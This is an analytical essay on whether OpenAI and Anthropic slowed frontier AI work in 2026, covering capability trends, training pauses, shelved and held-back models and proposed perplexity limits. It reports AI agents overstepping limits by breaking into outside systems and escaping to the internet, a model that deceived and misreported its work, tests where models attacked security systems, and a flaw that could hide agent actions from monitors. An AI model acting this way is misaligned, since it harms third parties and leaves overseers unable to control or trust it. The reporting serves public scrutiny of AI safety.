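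Human help is less of a problem for the November comparison, because METR's agents and the agents in OpenAI's new figures both worked alone. It would be a serious problem with the September data, which included tasks people had helped finish.

Naam is therefore right that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can do a week of a researcher's work, but the size of the gap is much less certain than his ratios suggest. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

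### Slower than forecast or slowing down

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the OpenAI data, and the answer changes with the success threshold. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
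| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's trend, but the length they could complete with 80% success barely grew. The 80% result agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth between June and October. The agents were getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. This could be because agents do some kinds of work badly at any length, which keeps their average success rate low even for short tasks.

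However, a small change in the data can shift the 80% row considerably. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time 7.6 months. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, including monthly results, but any estimate at 80% is sensitive to how success changes on short tasks.

This uncertainty affects forecasts more than the size of the gap does. OpenAI's agents would need about five doublings to become 33 times better. That would take 18 months at METR's pace, about two years if the doubling time is five months, and almost eight years if it is 19 months.

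Slow growth in the 80% horizon would be a good reason to distrust forecasts of automated research in 2027, but it would not show that progress had slowed. If a forecast assumes a doubling every three months and the real horizon doubles every six, the ratio of the forecast horizon to the real one will double in six months and quadruple in a year, even though the real pace never changed. In a passage about the original *AI 2027* scenario, Faisal reports that Naam found the gap had roughly tripled since June. That scenario expected progress to keep accelerating, so even steady progress would fall further behind it.

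OpenAI's data would show a slowdown only if growth were slower than in an earlier period measured the same way. The March and October figures give only one average rate for the seven months between them. That period includes the pause OpenAI announced in August, so the average can't show whether the pause slowed progress. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions may not be directly comparable, but OpenAI's figure gives no sign that its models were improving more slowly than the public frontier.

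## OpenAI's training pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice during those seven months, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It probably lost three or four weeks of work on its most advanced systems because of these interruptions, but it kept releasing other models in the meantime.

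| Interruption | What stopped | What continued | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | RL on the latest models meant for release | Other research, work on products | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Tighter security, wider monitoring |
| Largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | At least 10 days, until 28 August | OpenAI met its new security requirements |
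| September pause | Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models | Customers' use of released models, apparently | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Repairs, and a block on internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its release, planned for October | Work on its base model | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### The summer pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered their role on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each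 project before letting it resume.

The two-week pause was narrower, covering only reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for deployment. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give its exact dates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

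OpenAI delayed Astra, its next flagship model, for a different reason. On 7 August it said Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the delay was possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs then had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized safety work.

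On 18 August the largest planned RL run was still on hold, while OpenAI used smaller runs to study how its models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, with tight limits on who could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

### The September pause

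On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had spent part of the summer isolating its systems so that a single weakness would not allow internet access, but that work was evidently incomplete.

By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed a much wider pause. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, but OpenAI later gave the September escape as the cause.

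The best source for the length of the pause is OpenAI's statement of 23 October, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The statement came out 33 days after the pause began, so anyone who had assumed until then that training was still stopped would have thought the pause was three times as long as it was.

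Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. But in a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

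The pause may also have inflated the 62% rise in OpenAI researchers' use of agents between September and October. If the figures are monthly averages and researchers used no agents during the last 11 days of September, a return to normal use in October would account for a 58% rise. The pause's effect was probably smaller, because researchers could still have used less capable models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

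On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that the model gave up less often when a task became hard. This persistence may be related to the overstepping, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to look for a way around a restriction.

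Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Good results for one version evidently don't guarantee that the next will behave as well.

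OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify because it fits the definitions of both voluntary restraint and a technical limit. There is no sign that a government forced the decision, and OpenAI could have lowered the standard it had set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But the model missed that bar because training had failed to produce the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because it had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where customers need to know what an agent has done.

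OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's *base model*, the product of pretraining, for further reinforcement learning, as Moon reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). It therefore had to redo only the later training. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, customers would have had an improved Astra 17 to 47 days sooner.

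### How much time OpenAI lost

OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published an estimate of the time lost. The known dates give rough limits:

| Work | Days stopped |
|---|---|
| RL on models meant for release | 25 |
| Largest planned RL run | 21 to 50 |
| Pretraining | 0 to 11 |

The first row adds the 14 days in summer to the 11 in September. The range for the largest run depends on whether the hold began on 20 July or shortly before 18 August. It also rests on the assumption that the September pause stopped this run again. The range for pretraining is uncertain because OpenAI's statement about the restart mentions only RL and internal use.

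A reasonable estimate is that the pauses set OpenAI back three or four weeks, with a plausible range of about two to seven. The setback may be shorter than the pauses themselves because researchers could do other work in the meantime, and OpenAI would have needed some of the security improvements eventually. If half of the company's progress depended on the work that stopped for 25 days, it lost about 12 days. The loss could have been as high as 50 days if later models depended mainly on the largest run.

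A loss of this size would be very hard to detect from outside. OpenAI's internal capability index had been rising by 16.4 points a year, which is a gain of 1.1 points in 25 days or 2.2 points in 50. Even 2.2 points is about equal to the uncertainty in a single score on the public index.

The new safeguards could eventually delay OpenAI's research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. If those models accounted for half of OpenAI's research computing, the same research would need 10% more computing in total. With a fixed supply of machines, the company would lose the equivalent of almost five weeks of research every year. The investigation itself was cheaper, and experts told Fortune that it had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

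### Repairs or restraint

OpenAI seems to have lost most of the time to fixing problems rather than to restraint. Both pauses followed a security failure, and OpenAI resumed once it had made changes. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because agents that break into other organisations' systems expose it to lawsuits and regulation. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down while its systems were working properly.

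The delay to GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI delayed it for being unusually capable. OpenAI also went further than fixing a known security flaw when it kept the largest RL run on hold until it had better evidence that its models would behave as intended.

OpenAI was partly following its own rules, because its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model as capable as Astra. But the company could have weakened those rules, which it was already rewriting in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Instead, it delayed Astra, which began to reach customers only 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay.

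### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In the autumn, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would apply before anything had gone wrong. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made an early version of this case in *An Alien Mind* (2026), nine days after the largest run restarted. He wanted mandatory safety standards enforced by outsiders, such as auditors or government agencies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly determine how fast AI could advance.

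On 22 November he suggested basing shared limits on perplexity, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the text.

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

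The first and last columns below come from the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle two are calculated from the first, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
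| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | An upgraded model: major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

These small differences compound because they apply to every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times more probable.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing the research. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the data as rare evidence from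 a closed company that pretraining still works, after the reports of late 2024 had put that in doubt.

The pauses could still have had an effect. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, and the pauses mainly stopped reinforcement learning, so the chart would look much the same even if the pauses had delayed OpenAI's finished models by months.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, which cuts text into tokens. The newer tokens are longer on average, so they are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress before 2026 and exaggerates the later speed-up. But a change made in 2024 can't explain a sharp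 bend in February 2026.

### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and he expects this method to become less reliable. One condition for going further could be that developers have found a replacement.

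There may be little time to agree on one. At the recent pace, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the pace before 2026, the same declines would have taken roughly three to four years.

A common limit would require companies to measure their models in the same way. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose a model scores 0.80 per token on a text of 100 tokens, for a total of 80. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 130 tokens, its score is 80/130, or about 0.62. The second model would appear to have passed a limit of 0.68 even though it was no better than the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but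 the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

A perplexity limit would also allow reinforcement learning to continue. A company could stop improving its base models and still use reinforcement learning to make them much more capable, as OpenAI did when it built its first reasoning models. thezvi considers perplexity useful but says it leaves out at least half of what matters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

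Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check that companies complied, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founder Greg Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wanted the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

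Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but did not say how large it was. They complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. This is a good argument for shared rules, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. For the same reason, the essay is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down by itself. Neither Pachocki nor the two founders named a score at which OpenAI would stop if its competitors carried on.

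## Anthropic's held-back model and postponed training run

Anthropic twice delayed its work in 2026 when, by its own account, nothing had yet gone wrong. It withheld its Claude Mythos model from the general public from February to June, and in the autumn it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei described the second delay on 30 November, the day Altman and Brockman published their essay. Postponing pretraining delays development, whereas Anthropic could still use Mythos in its own research while withholding it from the public.

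### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not offer the model to the public because it could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help. thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to partners working on cyber defence through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

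thezvi took Anthropic's word for the danger, partly because the claim would have backfired quickly if the large technology and security firms in the programme had found it false. The published evidence had gaps, though. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with ordinary bug-finding tools or reported how often it raised false alarms, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026).

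R&D World suggested that a shortage of computing power had also shaped the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, explained that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". Anthropic's chat service had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an availability of 98.73%.

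These facts show that Anthropic was short of capacity, but not that this was why it held Mythos back. It could have rationed the model with a high price or tight usage limits instead of choosing customers by whether they defended software. The shortage probably meant that Anthropic gave up less revenue by being cautious, since it could not have served many Mythos customers anyway. Working with partners also had a commercial benefit. One expert told Fortune (2026) that it appealed to companies' security chiefs, who influence what their firms buy.

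In October, Amodei gave his own estimate of how much Anthropic lost by waiting, in a reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, he listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. He wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. By waiting, he wrote, the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

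The public scores are roughly consistent with this. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, but Fable 5, the public version of the later Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on the ECI in June. The best public model in February, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. If Anthropic's February model had been as good as Fable 5, it would have been about five months ahead, assuming scores rise by 15 points a year. It was probably weaker. If it was on Epoch AI's trend line for April, as Todd's account suggests, it would have scored about 160 and been nearly three months ahead. On either estimate, most of the lead had gone by June, when Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

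The restriction gave defenders only a short head start. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### From a pledge to pause to "pacing"

In February, the month it first had Mythos-class models, Anthropic also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it wrote for itself on developing more capable models. Since 2023, the policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the leading American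 companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a lead large enough to require a pause.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* described the old pledge as Anthropic's last binding commitment, though it was never legally binding, since Anthropic could rewrite it and did. But the pledge let outsiders compare the company's conduct with a published condition for stopping. A voluntary rule can also serve as a model for legislation, because it is easier for legislators to require what companies already do. Anthropic lost some of this influence over legislation when it removed its strictest rule.

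In July the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which pacing meant something milder than stopping. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gave examples of pacing, such as offering models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training.

Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks because of security failures, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Anthropic had reported in late July that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its October prospectus disclosed that four models had done so, in sessions lasting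 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the test environment connected to the internet. The pause is separate from the postponed pretraining, which Amodei says was unrelated to any incident.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was helping to build its successors and had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly controlled agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

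Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Current models could teach them a great deal, and he believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's;
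- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed by companies in democratic countries with their governments' help;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Releasing a finished model is consistent with a promise to develop the next one more slowly, but it suggests Anthropic still felt the commercial pressure Amodei wanted everyone to resist.

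### What Anthropic delayed in November

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described delays at four different points in the life of a model:

| Stage | What Anthropic changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks, longer if safety work falls behind |
| Use in research | Barred new frontier models from helping to improve their successors | 14 days after training each one |
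| Internal deployment | Pushed back full use of one frontier model inside the company | No date announced |
| General release | Put new frontier models on hold | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

Press reports often confused the held-back model with the postponed training run. Scripps News led with the release hold, while most others led with the training delay. In October, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) both wrote that Anthropic paused training, which sounds as if it interrupted a run, but it postponed one that had not begun. The model waiting for pretraining doesn't exist yet, so it can't be one of those Anthropic is holding back from release.

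Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which seems inconsistent with the release hold. The hold may have begun after those releases, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* described it as recent on 30 November. It may also cover only more capable models, since the 5.2 versions were updates to existing ones and Tech Trenches describes the hold as applying to some newer models. METR's November report covered three unreleased Anthropic models, so even if the 5.2 versions came from one of these, two could still be on hold.

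Holding back a model for long could cost Anthropic a lot of money. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But its most recent models had been on sale for only three weeks when the essay came out, so Anthropic had not yet given up much revenue.

Anthropic also used the extra time to reassign staff. Dozens of engineers had left capabilities work for security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A total of about 150 would be roughly 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but a larger share of its technical staff. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and began training sensitive models on isolated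 groups of computers. If the staff stay in their new jobs, the reassignments could slow capabilities research for longer than the six weeks.

### The same delay in the prospectus

Anthropic had already disclosed, in the risk factors of its October prospectus, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

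The dates in the two accounts are compatible. If pretraining starts on 1 January after a delay of exactly six weeks, the original date was 20 November, so Anthropic could have decided on the delay before it filed in October. The reasons differ slightly. The prospectus mentions stronger protection against the theft of the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of both weight security and alignment than it had at the time. The weights are also the company's most valuable property, so delaying to protect them would make business sense even without any concern for public safety.

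Anthropic had a reason to make the cost of the delay sound large in both the prospectus and the essay, so neither is good evidence of how large it will be. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over risks they weren't told about. In the essay, a high cost made Anthropic's commitment look more serious.

thezvi found a bigger conflict elsewhere in the prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it "closed the loop" by having AI improve AI. It also left pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, to the industry as a whole. The later 14-day wait went slightly beyond that, but a company whose business plan depends on AI improving AI has a strong incentive to keep such waits short.

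### How much six weeks is worth

At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about 1.7 points in six weeks:

15 × 42/365 ≈ 1.7.

| Time | Progress at 15 points a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 0.6 |
| Six weeks (postponed pretraining) | 1.7 |
| 60 to 90 days (the wait Amodei wants in law) | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| About four months (Mythos) | 5 |
| One to two years (the extra time Amodei hoped for in September) | 15 to 30 |

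A shortfall of 1.7 points is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, so the public index probably won't show it. Any effect would also take some time to appear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. Reinforcement learning and testing come after pretraining, so the delay will affect Anthropic's releases in 2027.

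The delay could set Anthropic back by more than 1.7 points. If its models are improving at twice the industry's usual pace, as METR's estimate could imply, six weeks would amount to about 3.5 points. But the delay slows the whole frontier only if Anthropic's next model would have been the best one available.

The loss could also be smaller. In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some, but not all, of the delay. Suppose that half of each new model's improvement comes from methods that researchers develop in small experiments. The January run would then start with six extra weeks of work on those methods, and the net loss would fall from 1.7 points to about 0.9. Anthropic can also use the machines it would have needed for pretraining to run experiments or serve customers. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips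 and servers and has to pay for them whether or not it starts a new model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but if OpenAI lost three or four weeks to its own pauses, Anthropic lost only two or three weeks relative to its closest rival.

### Would a 14-day wait slow anything down?

Amodei compared waiting periods to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The waiting periods keep AI's improvement of AI from running out of control, and they give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

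Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He assumes that an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop is six Claude generations away, and that no progress happens during each wait. The rule would then delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Under the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

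Even 84 days is an overestimate, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses about 1.4 days of work. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the wait loses the full 14 days. A waiting period therefore slows research little unless the new model is a big improvement, which is when a delay would be most useful. For now, its main value is giving people time to examine the model. A company that already tests its models for two weeks before using them in research would lose nothing by adopting the rule.

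Häggström would prefer Anthropic to stop even if its rivals do not. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

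RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

This argument assumes that stopping would not influence anyone else. If it had a probability *q* of making the others stop as well, and a general halt were certain to end well, stopping would be the better choice when

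*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

that is, when *q* is above 50%. RogerDearnaley's percentages are illustrative, but they show what the disagreement depends on. Someone who thinks that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, or that a dramatic halt would probably spread, should favour stopping. Amodei's own strategy, which he calls the "race to the top", also assumes that rivals copy what Anthropic does, though he has in mind smaller steps that are compatible with staying in the lead.

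### The timing of the announcement

Critics noticed that the essay came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that all year the company's warnings have coincided with product launches or fundraising, and that its delays affected models nobody could see while its moneymaking products arrived on schedule. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but it is weak evidence because an index provider was also adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

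The order of events makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay to sell shares. Before the listing, the company disclosed the delay in about 94 pages of risks. Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure only after the company had raised its $81 billion. Anthropic still benefits from a high share price, for example when it pays staff in shares, so the timing may have been deliberate even though the delay was real.

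Others suspect a political motive. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written around the leading laboratories would protect them from new competitors. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had been pitching a different bill in private. A draft leaked in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while Amodei's essay said states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic had already promised to revise that part of the draft after it leaked. These criticisms are a good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports, but they have little bearing on whether the postponed run was a real delay.

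### Who could check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to start. The prospectus is the best evidence that the company postponed something, since a false statement there could expose it to legal action, as Tech Trenches accepts.

The prospectus doesn't show how much the postponement changed. In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, because the last of the three training runs METR described had ended only in September or October. If the machines would have been busy with those models until late December, moving the official start to January hardly delayed the new run.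 Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but employees would have less reason to speak out about a real delay that happened to be convenient.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what qualifies. For instance, researchers might use a new model to improve the tools that monitor other models, and those tools could then speed up capabilities research.

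Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could check much of this by looking up the planned start date, seeing what the machines were doing in December and reading the logs of jobs that used a new model. Amodei called such evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and Anthropic has begun to work with them. But thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

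## How to tell a chosen delay from a forced one

Without that kind of access, outsiders have to work out the reason for a delay from very little evidence. A model that a company is holding back looks the same to them as one that doesn't work, one that is waiting for chips or one that a government has blocked, because none of them has been released. The company usually offers an explanation, but it has reasons to call a forced delay a choice. Citing extra safety work alarms investors less than admitting to a failed training run, and it makes the company look responsible while governments decide how to regulate it.

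### What a company's own statement is worth

A company's statement that it chose a delay proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that companies choose 30% of their delays and say so in 90% of those cases, but also claim to have chosen 60% of the delays that were forced on them. A delay that a company claims to have chosen would then have about a 39% chance of being chosen, up from 30% without the claim.

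| Out of 1,000 delays (invented) | Chosen | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| All delays | 300 | 700 |
| The company says it chose the delay | 270 | 420 |
| Outside testers also find that the model works well | 243 | 63 |

Before the company says anything, the chance that it chose the delay is 30%. Its statement raises this only to 270/690, or 39%, because companies with forced delays often say the same thing. Outside testers then find a working model, which raises the chance to 243/306, or 79%, because in this example they would find one in 90% of chosen delays and only 15% of forced ones.

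We learn more when a company doesn't claim that it chose a delay than when it does. Companies make no such claim in 30 of the chosen delays and 280 of the forced ones, so its absence raises the chance that the delay was forced from 70% to 90%. For the same reason, OpenAI's admission that its September pause followed an agent's escape deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own caution.

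### Five tests

A company can only hold back a capability it has, so the most useful test is whether the capability exists inside the company. If partners or outside testers are already using the model, technical failure probably isn't the reason it is not on the market. A government order or a shortage of machines to serve customers could still be the reason. The test doesn't work for a model the company hasn't trained yet.

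A chip shortage should slow most of a company's work, so if a single model is late while the rest arrive on time, the trouble probably lies with that model. This comparison doesn't show whether the company held the model back out of caution or because something failed. A shortage may also delay only the largest model, because that model needs the most machines.

If rivals slow at the same time, they may share a cause, such as scarce memory, a new regulation or a method that has stopped working. A company that slows alone more likely has a reason of its own. Rivals could also have agreed to slow down together, though they would probably announce it.

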